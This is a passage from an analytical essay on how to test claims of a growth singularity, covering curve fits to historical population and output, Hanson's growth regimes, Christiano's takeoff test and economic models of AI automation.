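Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly missing the other. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years and each loop multiplies A by 2 to the power A, so that A soon has too many digits to write down. There is no singularity, because the total time the loops take, the sum of 1/n, grows without limit. Now suppose the nth loop takes slightly less time, one year divided by n to the power 1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. This path is singular, and A reaches infinity after about 101 years.

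Falling doubling times can therefore mislead people even when they seem to match Solomonoff's series exactly. If every loop takes a year, and A doubles once in the first loop, twice in the second and four times in the third, the doubling time falls from a year to six months to three months. But the third loop contains four of the three-month doublings, so it still takes a year. Applying Ord's test requires measuring the length of the loop itself, and he suggests that governments might require AI companies to report theirs.

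Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes. Other loops, such as designing a new way to make chips, can take decades. If the generation time stops falling and each loop still improves A by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, though perhaps extremely fast. Ord's default outcome is growth that is super-exponential but not singular, followed by steady exponential growth and eventually a plateau.

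It isn't clear that everyone should accept "very unlikely". He argues from examples of loops that have a floor, and a sceptic might want a general reason why every loop must have one. But an advocate of a literal singularity needs the stronger claim that some important loop has no floor, which nobody in this literature seems prepared to defend.

### Singularities that vanish when the measure changes

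Researchers disagree about how to measure AI capability, and whether growth is exponential can depend on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose usual rating has risen roughly linearly. The rating is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a given opponent have risen exponentially over the same period.

If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, so an analyst who uses either one will find the same singularity. The choice of measure matters when one measure has a ceiling and the other does not. Suppose a machine gets 99% of its tasks right, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The number of tasks it completes between failures rises from about 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, and would be infinite if the machine ever became perfect, even though its accuracy would have risen only from 99.99% to 100%. Ord uses the physicists' term "coordinate singularity" for an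 infinity that comes from the choice of scale.

He gives the same warning about a popular measure from the research organisation METR, the length of the tasks (in human working time) that an AI system can complete. The measure would become infinite if a system did every task of the kinds tested with perfect reliability. That system might still be poor at learning new things or at work nobody has thought of testing.

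This seems to weaken Kendiukhov's argument for the strict definition. He favours it because infinite capability exceeds any threshold, so a strict singularity would satisfy all the other definitions too. That is true only if the quantity that becomes infinite is the one the other definitions are about. For example, the time between failures could become infinite without any mind becoming greater than ours.

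### From capability to output

The Singularity Theorem holds for any quantity that grows through a loop of this kind, because nothing in its proof is specific to AI. It therefore holds for output if the economy grows by investing part of what it produces in the means to produce more.

The loop is slower for output, though. Plants take time to build, concrete takes time to set, and drug trials take time to show whether patients get better. Smarter machines could shorten many of these times, perhaps by a lot, but the strict definition requires the time for a full loop to fall towards zero. If building a robot factory with robots always takes at least a month, and all growth has to pass through that step, then output is finite at every date no matter how good the robots are. For the same reason, a singularity in AI capability would not automatically lead to one in output.

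Someone could object that an increasing part of output is software and other digital services, which hardly need factories. The digital part would then have to become infinite by itself, and whether total output did too would depend on how statisticians value it. Suppose that computing makes up 1% of spending and its quantity rises a millionfold, while everything else stays the same. Output has risen about ten-thousandfold at the old prices, but has hardly risen at the new prices, because a calculation now costs next to nothing. If the quantity of computing became infinite, output would too at the old prices, but might not at the new ones. Such an infinity would be the economic counterpart of Ord's coordinate singularity, because a different price index would remove it.

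### Fits to population and output

Most attempts to find singular growth in real data have fitted curves to the long history of population and output. In the most famous, from 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population. Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they used 24 estimates from the literature, running from the year 0 to 1958. The best fit had an exponent of almost exactly 2 and implied that population would become infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They picked Friday 13 November, evidently as a joke.

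The curve predicted world population well for a long time. Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to the interactive web page *End of the world in 2026?*, the two diverged around 2000. The curve predicted about 27 billion people by 2020, but there were fewer than 8 billion. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, Li and colleagues noted that world population was still finite.

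The population growth rate showed the departure from a hyperbolic path much earlier. On such a path the rate has to keep rising, but it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. For at least a quarter of a century, the size of the population still appeared to fit the curve while its growth rate was falling. Tests for singular growth should therefore start with the growth rate.

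The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993. He took population estimates back a million years and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which is r = 2 again. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and in Kremer's equations the combination makes both population and productivity grow hyperbolically. His work makes the old pattern much less mysterious, and it also shows what could break it. The loop needs extra output to result in extra people, and in most of the world people have had fewer children as they got richer. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point that if ideas are getting harder to find, an exponentially growing population is only enough to keep growth steady. On that view it is no surprise that growth hasn't sped up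 since 1880. (Whether AI researchers could stand in for the missing children is a question about what would push r above 1 in a modern economy.)

The record of output has much the same shape, and studies of it disagree about the exponent. If r is 2, one divided by output falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date output becomes infinite. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) applies this test to the historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world GDP and finds a straight line from AD 1000 to 1955, after which growth became slower and roughly exponential. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) instead multiplies a hyperbola for population by another for the surplus each person produces. World output then follows the square of a hyperbola until the early 1970s, which corresponds to r = 1.5. An economy now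 growing at 3% a year would reach infinite output in 33 years if r is 2, and in 67 years if r is 1.5. In both analyses, however, the acceleration ended decades ago.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated a singularity date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. They used population and world GDP from the year 0 to 1998 and share indices that included a reconstruction of the Dow Jones back to 1790. They first fixed a date, plotted the data against the time remaining on logarithmic scales, and checked whether the points made a straight line. Several dates produced about equally straight lines. When they fitted the date by computer instead, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index, but they didn't consider these dates reliable. They then added oscillations that get faster as the singularity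 approaches, to explain the fluctuations around the curve and estimate the date more precisely.

It is hard to have much confidence in the 2052 date. The dates from all three simpler fits fall outside the final range, and a curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always match fluctuating data better. Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date. They interpreted this as the rounding-off expected near a real singularity and a sign that the transition had begun. That may be right, but it would mean that both a rise and a fall in the growth rate count in favour of the theory.

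Roodman's fit is the most careful of these. He assembled gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted a version of the equation with random shocks, so that plagues and booms alter the economy's later path. Because of these shocks, the date of infinite output varies widely across twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one and is still finite in the year 5000 in others. Starting from actual output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never becomes infinite. Roodman thought it the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but suggested that this meant little.

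He had good reasons for the joke. He tested the equation by predicting each output figure from only the earlier data. Actual output was above the 90th percentile of the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the equation were right, the errors would be scattered at random. The 16-year margin also depends on the equation being right, since it accounts only for the shocks and the imprecision of the fit.

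The output data are also less independent of the population studies than they look. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early output are largely population multiplied by a subsistence income. The estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400. A fit to 12,000 years of output is therefore another fit to population for most of those years, and it relies on a link between output and births that no longer holds. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median of 2047, but uses the result as an outside view to weigh against the ordinary expectation of 2.5% growth or less, and as evidence that the world economy may be less stable than it looks.

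### What a finite record can show

More or better data would not remove the basic difficulty, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) for values of A up to infinity, and data cover only the values reached so far. Weak feedback could become strong enough later, and strong feedback could fade. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without a firm assumption about the shape of f. On the web page about von Foerster's curve, visitors can set the date to 2100, change the exponent slightly, and get another reasonably good fit to population.

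Even telling acceleration from steady growth, which is easier, has limits. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement in AI as it occurs, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if there were an explosion. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about eight of them to reduce the chance of error to 5%, according to their approximate formula. By the ninth, less than a tenth of the expected time to infinity would be left. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no test with a fixed number of observations is sure to detect it, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none. The observer also only has to choose between exponential and singular growth, without considering the paths Ord describes between them.

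A particular forecast can fail, as von Foerster's did, but the general claim that growth is singular survives because its date can always be moved later. We can therefore conclude only that a singular curve fitted a period of growth better than the alternatives over a certain range, not that the growth *was* singular. That conclusion deserves more weight if the estimate of r is well above 1, if it has remained so as output grew, and if someone has measured the loop and found it getting shorter with no sign of a lower limit. An estimate of 1.05 with an error of 0.1 adds almost no support.

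### The objection that nothing becomes infinite

Many people immediately dismiss the strict definition because no economy on a finite planet can produce an infinite amount of anything. The growth economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas".

The objection is correct about the real world, but it would also count against exponential growth, which would outgrow any planet if it continued long enough. Biologists still use exponentials to model a bacterial colony's early growth, then switch to a curve that levels off when the food runs out. Ord argues that singular models can also be right for a limited time. A hyperbola may describe a long period of growth better than any equally simple curve, and may even explain it, before it stops fitting.

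How long the equation stays useful depends on the delays. In the earlier example, growth starts at 3% and r = 2. If new plants take two years to build, the equation has stopped being credible by four years before the date at which output would become infinite. Each doubling on the hyperbolic path takes half of the time remaining, so output would then have to double in two years, and an economy growing by this route can't keep doubling faster than it can build new plants. At that point output is a little over eight times its starting level and growth is 25% a year, still below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. With a delay of six months, the equation could stay credible until output had risen about 33-fold.

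Johansen and Sornette take a singularity to mark an abrupt change of regime, but the mathematics doesn't determine what the new regime is. Growth could level off at a high steady rate, or stop. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosive growth in his simulation exhausted them and output collapsed.

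## Testing whether growth has moved to a much faster regime

A growth regime is a long period in which output doubles at a roughly steady pace. Under this test, a singularity is a quick move from one regime to a much faster one, and nothing has to become infinite. A world economy that went from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month, kept that up for two years and then slowed down would easily qualify.

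### Three regimes in two million years

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced those for the most ancient periods with newer population figures, giving 54 data points over two million years. He then looked for a few exponential curves that together would reproduce the data.

The simplest way to combine them is to add them. A foraging economy might double every 230,000 years while a tiny farming economy inside it doubles every 860. For a long time farming is too small to affect the total. Once it outgrows foraging, the total also doubles about every 860 years, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

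Addition reproduced the change to farming well but made the change to industry too abrupt. Hanson could fix this with a fourth curve, which doubles every 58 years and has no obvious historical meaning. He preferred to keep three curves and combine them with a formula whose sharpness he could adjust:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old economy and y is the output of the new one. If a is 1, the formula simply adds them. A very large a makes the switch instant, and a value near zero makes it extremely slow. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farms competing with hunters for land and labour, while industry and farming made each other more productive.

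| Regime | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, preferred formula |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The two versions fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. A smooth hyperbola fit much worse, with an average error of 10%, though it has fewer adjustable parameters.

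To guess at the next regime, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. In his preferred version, the farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 145 times as fast as the farming economy. He added a more speculative jump, from the growth of animal brains over 550 million years to the growth of the foraging population. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these three factors gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, respectively.

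That forecast looks precise only because of the choice of formula. The four-curve version gives anything from under three weeks to four years, because it splits the Industrial Revolution into a 15-fold jump and a fourfold one. Hanson's mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a range of one month to four years, and in the abstract of a later version of his paper (2000) he wrote in terms of days.

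The popular version of the forecast also seems to contain an error. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson starts from a world economy that doubles every 15 years, speeds it up by between 60-fold and 250-fold, and gets a doubling time of a week to a month. Those figures give three weeks to three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time in his older model, which the article doesn't mention.

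Hanson checked what his method would have predicted in 1900. Using data up to that year, the four-curve version gives 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, compared with the actual 37-fold. His preferred version gives only 22-fold, because it dates the arrival of the industrial regime to around 2060, whereas with the full data it gives 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But the preferred version doesn't fit later growth rates well. Putting his published numbers back into the formula gives world growth of almost 6% in 2026. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 3.1% in April, according to Exame's *País que mais crescerá no mundo é vizinho do Brasil* (2026).

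Two transitions are very little to generalise from, and one of them happened in prehistory. Hanson relied on just two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million by 750,000 BC. The genetic evidence was consistent with steady growth throughout that period, but far from proof of it. The existence of separate regimes is also open to doubt. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, accepts that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest, but says continuous acceleration could explain this as well as a new regime could.

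Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects to the assumption that the jumps stay about the same size. If every regime lasts a similar number of doublings, and output in each doubles a hundred times as fast as in the last, the lengths of the regimes add up to a finite total and output becomes infinite within that time. The essay instead proposes jumps that shrink fourfold each time, from 250 to 60 to 15, which would make the next doubling time about a year. This assumption is no less arbitrary than Hanson's. Two data points are too few to choose between them, and their forecasts of the next doubling time differ by a factor of 25 or more.

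### Slow and fast growth in Hanson's investment model

Earlier in 1998, in the essay that asked whether a singularity was just around the corner, Hanson had defined the fast regime by what limits growth. His model has three relations:

- Investors demand a return equal to their impatience, p, plus the growth of consumption per person, g. (This holds for his standard degree of risk aversion.)
- They keep only a share, i, of the total return on capital, A, because other people copy and benefit from what they build. So iA = p + g.
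- Total growth is sA, where s is the share of capital that makes more capital. It also equals g plus population growth, n.

Eliminating A and g, and writing x for s/i, gives

total growth = (p − n) · x / (1 − x)

Hanson set p at 3% and, for 1995, n at 1.4% and x at 68%, which gives 3.4% growth. If x rose to 90%, growth would be 14.4%, and at 98% it would be 78%. When x is low, people's impatience holds the rate of return nearly constant, so better technology mostly leads them to invest a larger share. As x nears 100%, that share can hardly rise further, so better technology raises returns and growth instead.

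Hanson estimated that x had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and extrapolated that it would reach nearly 100% around 2150. He warned that the growth estimate behind the 1750 figure was very crude. He also doubted that any single invention could bring x close to 100% sooner, because it would have to raise the return on the worst project still being funded. Generating electricity almost for free wouldn't raise that return enough, for example, because consumers pay mostly for transporting the power.

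The essay is dated March 1998. By June, Hanson had used the historical method and wrote that a much faster regime might arrive within 50 years. He was not very confident in either date, but the difference between them shows how much the answer depends on the model, even for the same economist.

### What a judge has to decide

A judge still has to choose a threshold. The most obvious choice is a level of annual growth, and 20%, 30% (Davidson's threshold) and 100% are natural candidates. The table compares them with the IMF's figure of 3.1% for the world. The last row shows what another 60-fold jump, the size IEEE Spectrum gives for the shift from farming to industry, would mean today.

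| Annual growth | Doubling time | Speed-up over 3.1% growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6-fold | 38 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 9-fold | 26 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 23-fold | 10 years |
| 525% | 4.5 months | 60-fold | 3.8 years |

The size of the jump is a separate criterion from the level of growth, and the two can give different answers. Even 100% growth would be a smaller jump than the Industrial Revolution was. Yet the Industrial Revolution reached none of these levels, since a doubling time of 15 years means growth of less than 5% a year. The size of the jump also depends on what counts as a regime. If Hanson's 58-year curve is a regime and not part of the transition, the next step was only fourfold, and a fourfold step today would bring growth to about 13%.

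The change must also be quick. Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum that each past switch took less time than the old regime took to double. The change to farming took a few millennia when the population was doubling every quarter of a million years, and the change to industry took a few centuries when output was doubling every 900 years. An economy growing at 3.1% doubles in about 23 years, so by his rule the next switch would have to take less time than that. Without a limit like this, a climb from 3% to 30% over several generations would count, even though no single generation would have experienced a break.

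Fast growth's duration is better measured in doublings of output than in years, because a minimum number of years penalises the fastest regimes. Ten years allows fewer than four doublings at 30% growth, but about 260 at Hanson's two-week doubling time. By his count, output doubled nine times under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. A minimum of three doublings is lenient by comparison, and would still take eight years to meet at 30% growth.

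Finally, the judge must choose whether to measure the output of the world or of a single country. A regime in Hanson's sense describes the world economy, and world output is the safer measure because local luck largely averages out. Measuring a single country would give an earlier warning, but it would also include several kinds of growth that have nothing to do with a singularity.

### Christiano's test of how sudden the change is

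The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that needs no fixed date or starting rate. He asked whether world output will double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. He calls the change a slow takeoff if it does and a fast takeoff if it doesn't.

Suppose that growth in successive years is 8%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 70% and 100%. Output more than doubles over the four years ending with the 45% year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 3%, 15% and then 100%, output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before the year it doubles, so the takeoff counts as fast. In both cases the economy ends up doubling in a year, so a "slow" result is no evidence against a singularity. The test separates sudden changes from less sudden ones, and establishing that there was a change at all requires another criterion.

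Even a slow takeoff could be over very quickly. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people completely and whose output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do, because total output then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI produced only about one-eightieth as much as people. If human output stays constant, the economy grows by 2.4%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in consecutive years. Output almost doubles over the first four of those years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, making the takeoff "slow". If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the one-year doubling would start when AI produced only half as much as people, and the takeoff would be fast.

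AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to history. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The same thing probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when output doubled in 6,000 years without having doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. It hasn't happened since 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this measure. The data come mostly from DeLong, so the paper reanalyzes Hanson's evidence and doesn't add to it. When the records are a thousand years apart, a thousand years may also be the shortest doubling time they can show.

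### Fast growth that should not count

Guyana began to pump oil at the end of 2019. Its output grew by 62.3% in 2022, according to the IMF (2023), and by 33.8% and 43.6% in the next two years, according to the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). ABC Color's *La economía de Guyana continúa expandiéndose* (2026) reports growth of more than 19% in 2025 and an IMF forecast of 22.3% for 2026. If the forecast is right, Guyana will have averaged about 35% a year for five years, which is above Davidson's threshold. (The forecasts for such an economy move a lot. The IMF's figure for 2026 had been 16.2% in April, according to Guyana's Department of Public Information (2026), in *Guyana set to remain Caribbean's fastest-growing economy*.)

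Measuring world output excludes Guyana, since it has about a million people, but it would also exclude a real change of regime in one small country. A better reason to exclude Guyana is that its oil growth is slowing. Oil made up almost two-thirds of its GDP in 2024, but that doesn't rule it out, because Hanson expects a new regime to begin as one fast-growing sector that takes over the economy. He also requires the new sector to keep up its speed after it has taken over. Guyana's oil output grew by 57.7% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. The IMF expects production to rise from a little over 900,000 barrels a day to 1.2 million in 2031, which is growth of about 5% a year (Cato 2026, *IMF Report Claims Guyana's Growth Is Reaching Workers, Households*). It expects the rest of the economy, which grew by 14% in 2025, to settle at about 7%.

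China's growth, unlike Guyana's, was broad and lasted for decades, so a test of breadth and duration would not exclude it. Official figures show output growing by an average of 9–10% a year for about thirty years after the reforms of 1978, a more than tenfold increase. A 20% threshold would exclude China, but a test that required only three times the world's usual growth rate for a generation would count its rise as a singularity. China could grow that fast because it was adopting machines and methods that richer countries already had, and its growth slowed as the gap narrowed. Ethiopia, for which the IMF forecast 9.2% growth in 2026, also has plenty left to adopt. A test can exclude both countries by requiring growth to speed up in the countries with the most advanced technology, which have nobody to copy.

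Recoveries can produce even higher rates. If a war halves a country's output, three years of growth at 26% only bring it back to where it was. American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, after the first pandemic lockdowns, but was still below its level at the end of 2019. Annualised rates can also mislead, since output rose by only about 8% during that quarter. AI Impacts found a much slower recovery in the world data, where output fell between 1100 and 1300 and then doubled in 300 years. That doubling came close to breaking the historical pattern. To exclude recoveries, a judge should start counting only when output has passed its previous peak or, more strictly, the level the old trend would have reached by then.

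### How long such growth could last

Critics of a growth threshold often want the growth to be "sustained". If that means lasting for generations, as it does when economists talk about 2% growth, then no explosive growth could qualify, because at 30% a year output would increase about 250-billion-fold in a century.

Hanson's argument about physical limits makes this more exact. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes him as saying that a world economy that doubles every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. The solar system has about 10⁵⁷ atoms and the galaxy about 10⁷⁰, so if output grew 10⁷⁰-fold, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as today's. The table shows how soon different growth rates would reach these factors.

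| Pace of growth | 10⁵⁷-fold | 10⁷⁰-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 15 years | 2,840 years | 3,490 years |
| 30% a year | 500 years | 614 years |
| 100% a year | 189 years | 233 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 7.3 years | 8.9 years |

The real limits must be tighter, because nobody could reach most of the galaxy in 614 years even at the speed of light. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson thought it very likely that a faster regime would run into fundamental limits within a few decades. Twenty doublings would be more than any earlier regime went through by his count, and at two years each they would take only forty years.

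Atoms are not units of value, though, and an economy might find ever more valuable ways to arrange the same matter. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) thinks it very unlikely that virtual reality could raise living standards without limit. Toby Ord replied at the time that even if matter has only finitely many distinguishable states, we don't know what limit that puts on value (quoted in *This can't go on*). Ord is right that counting atoms doesn't prove where growth must stop, but we can show that a fast regime is short without knowing the exact limit. If the limit were a factor of 10¹⁴⁰, the square of the galaxy's figure, an economy that doubled every two weeks would reach it in 18 years.

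Econlib (2009) found it strange that an economist who had speculated about an economy that doubles every few days should suddenly sound so pessimistic. The two positions are compatible, because faster growth makes limits matter sooner. A judge should therefore take "sustained" to mean several doublings rather than indefinite growth. A later slowdown doesn't show that there was no new regime.

### Whether it has happened before

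Anyone who defines a singularity as a quick jump to a much faster regime has to count the farming and industrial revolutions, as Hanson does. The statistician Cosma Shalizi also puts the singularity in the past, but hardly mentions growth rates. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he lists what people expect of a singularity and finds all of it in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially and made long-range prediction impossible. His list also includes the end of old limits on space and time, which railways and telegraphs would fit, and the rise of vast, inhuman systems that process information and exert control, which he identifies as markets and bureaucracies. In his view, the singularity was complete by the end of 1918. DeLong takes up the idea and divides the history since 1750 into two stages, one up to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and another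 up to 2010 that set the pattern of modern life. In Hanson's preferred formula, the industrial regime didn't become dominant until 2020. Writers who treat the same upheaval as a turning point therefore disagree by about a century on when it was complete, which is a problem for a concept meant to identify a sudden change.

For anyone who follows Vinge, this test leaves out what "singularity" is supposed to imply, which is that human affairs will pass out of human control or understanding. The Industrial Revolution would count as a singularity, even though people lived through it and their descendants can read about it in textbooks.

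The objection is right about what the word "singularity" would lose, but the definition would still exclude nearly all of history, with only two clear cases in two million years. The Industrial Revolution may also have been radical enough to deserve the word. A farmer from 1700 who saw a modern city might well agree that human affairs as he knew them had not continued.

People living through a change of regime may also be unable to see it in the growth rate. Hanson estimates that the doubling time of world output was about 900 years under farming and had fallen to around a century by 1750. That ninefold speed-up was about as large as a jump from 3.1% to 30% annual growth would be now. Yet growth in 1750 was only about 0.7% a year, so a single bad harvest could have hidden it.

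## Working out which growth path automation would produce

Automation could raise output once without changing the growth rate, raise the growth rate permanently, or make the growth rate climb without limit. The outcome depends mostly on how much of the work machines take over, and on whether that work includes building more machines and inventing better ones.

### A one-off rise from automating some tasks

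Suppose AI helps with tasks that make up a tenth of the economy's costs and cuts the cost of each by 30%. Production as a whole now costs 3% less, so the same people and machines can produce about 3% more. For small savings the rule is

rise in output ≈ share of costs affected × proportion saved

If firms take ten years to adopt the AI, growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its old rate. In this calculation, one year's saving does not increase the next year's.

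Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects AI to add roughly 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. The Korea Times column *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) estimates that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, would raise output by 20%. That estimate is generous because it assumes that people will buy twice as many manufactured goods and twice as much legal advice at the old prices. If they want everything in the same proportions as before, workers have to move to other sectors and output rises by only 11%. Spread over ten years, the full 20% would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth.

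One-off rises can follow one another, and growth continues for as long as they do. A single rise can also look explosive if it is large and quick. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at Epoch AI, includes this among its three arguments for explosive growth. If automation made output five times as large within six years, growth would average 31% a year, above Davidson's threshold, and then fall back. Output would have doubled just over twice, so someone who requires three doublings would not call it a new regime.

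### Faster steady growth from machines that replace workers

Economists often write output as

Y = A · Kᵃ · L¹⁻ᵃ

where Y is output, A is technology, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is labour. The exponent a is usually about 0.3. Doubling the machines without adding workers then raises output by only 23%, so an economy that just keeps buying machines gets less and less from each one.

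If machines can do everything that workers do, this limit disappears. Doubling the machines doubles output, and the equation shrinks to Y = A · K. When people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year,

growth rate = s · A − δ

For example, suppose each year every dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out. Growth is 10% minus 5%, or 5% a year. If every dollar of machines produced two dollars of output, growth would be 35% a year, which is faster but still exponential.

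Erdil and Besiroglu estimate growth in a version of this model in which the economy builds both AI workers and ordinary capital. They put the cost of computing and electricity for one AI worker at $15,000, which they get by dividing an estimate of the calculations a human brain performs in a year by the number of calculations a dollar buys. At that cost, growth exceeds 30% a year if people save about 20% of output, as Western countries often have. Construction delays of a few years reduce the rate only slightly.

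The result is sensitive to the cost of AI workers, though. By the same formula, AI workers that cost ten times as much would bring growth of about 6%, before subtracting for wear. The $15,000 estimate also assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes the cost of a robot body, so it fits desk work such as accounting better than physical work such as plumbing.

Saving matters just as much, because s multiplies everything else. In the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, growth is either 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Automation could raise saving by making investment more profitable and moving income to rich people, who save more. But it could also lower saving, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save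 now.

The basic mechanism is largely undisputed. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build copies of themselves, would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models. Moll and Imas, who doubt that it will happen soon, show that an ordinary undergraduate growth model produces a growth explosion once machines replace labour.

The analysis so far has held technology constant. If machines do all the production while humans still do all the research and improve A by 2% a year, the growth rate rises over time. In the example with 5% growth, it would be 7% at first (the extra two points come directly from better technology), then 17% after 35 years and 37% after 70. The growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, which Aghion, Jones and Jones call a Type I explosion.

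### Rising growth from automated research

A machine can be in only one factory at a time, but any number of people can use the chain rule of calculus at once. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* uses this example to explain the economist Paul Romer's insight about ideas. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can roughly double its output by copying what it already does, so any new ideas come as a bonus. The trouble is that ideas get harder to find. A standard equation for research, which Charles Jones did much to develop, covers both effects:

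growth rate of A = c · Rᵇ / Aᵈ

R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how much extra research helps, and is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

The long-run growth path depends on b divided by d. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the US economy from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort has to rise almost ninefold each time technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace. Rich countries have roughly managed this by training more and more researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that they can't do so indefinitely if populations stop growing, and therefore treats stagnation as a serious possibility alongside explosive growth.

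AI could take over the role that extra people played before about 1880, when richer societies still had more children and therefore more inventors. In Davidson's version of the loop, more ideas lead to more output, which pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

Partial automation of research doesn't necessarily start an explosion. Suppose that machines do a share f of the research, that they improve in step with A, and that the number of human researchers grows by n a year. Progress is steady when the growth in research just offsets the growing difficulty:

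b · (f · g + (1 − f) · n) = d · g

Solving for g, the growth rate of technology, gives

g = b · (1 − f) · n / (d − b · f)

For example, a field where ideas are still fairly easy to find might have b = 1, d = 0.5 and n = 2%. With no automation, technology grows at 4% a year. The rate is 6% if machines do a quarter of the research, 12% if they do 40%, and 22% if they do 45%. If automation stops at any of these points, the growth rate stops rising too.

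The denominator reaches zero when machines do half the research. If they do exactly half, the growth rate rises without limit but technology stays finite at every date. If they do more than half, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. The model can therefore produce a singularity while people still do nearly half the work. This result assumes that machines can make up for a shortage of human researchers fairly easily. If they can't, the shortage holds back the whole process.

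### Singular growth when feedback outruns difficulty

For the economy as a whole, the calculation has to include machines as well as ideas. Suppose output rises by 1%. The economy can invest 1% more in machines, which raises output by a per cent, where a is the exponent on K from earlier. It can also put 1% more into research, which in time raises technology by b/d per cent. If these two gains together exceed the original 1%, each round of growth produces a bigger one, and the condition for singular growth is

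a + b/d > 1

In today's economy, a is about 0.3 and b/d about 0.32. Their sum is 0.62, so the feedback fades and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines replaced all labour, a would rise to about 1 and the sum to about 1.32, so growth would accelerate. Charles Jones, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, similarly concludes that an economy gets increasing returns from things it can accumulate when capital replaces all labour in making both goods and ideas.

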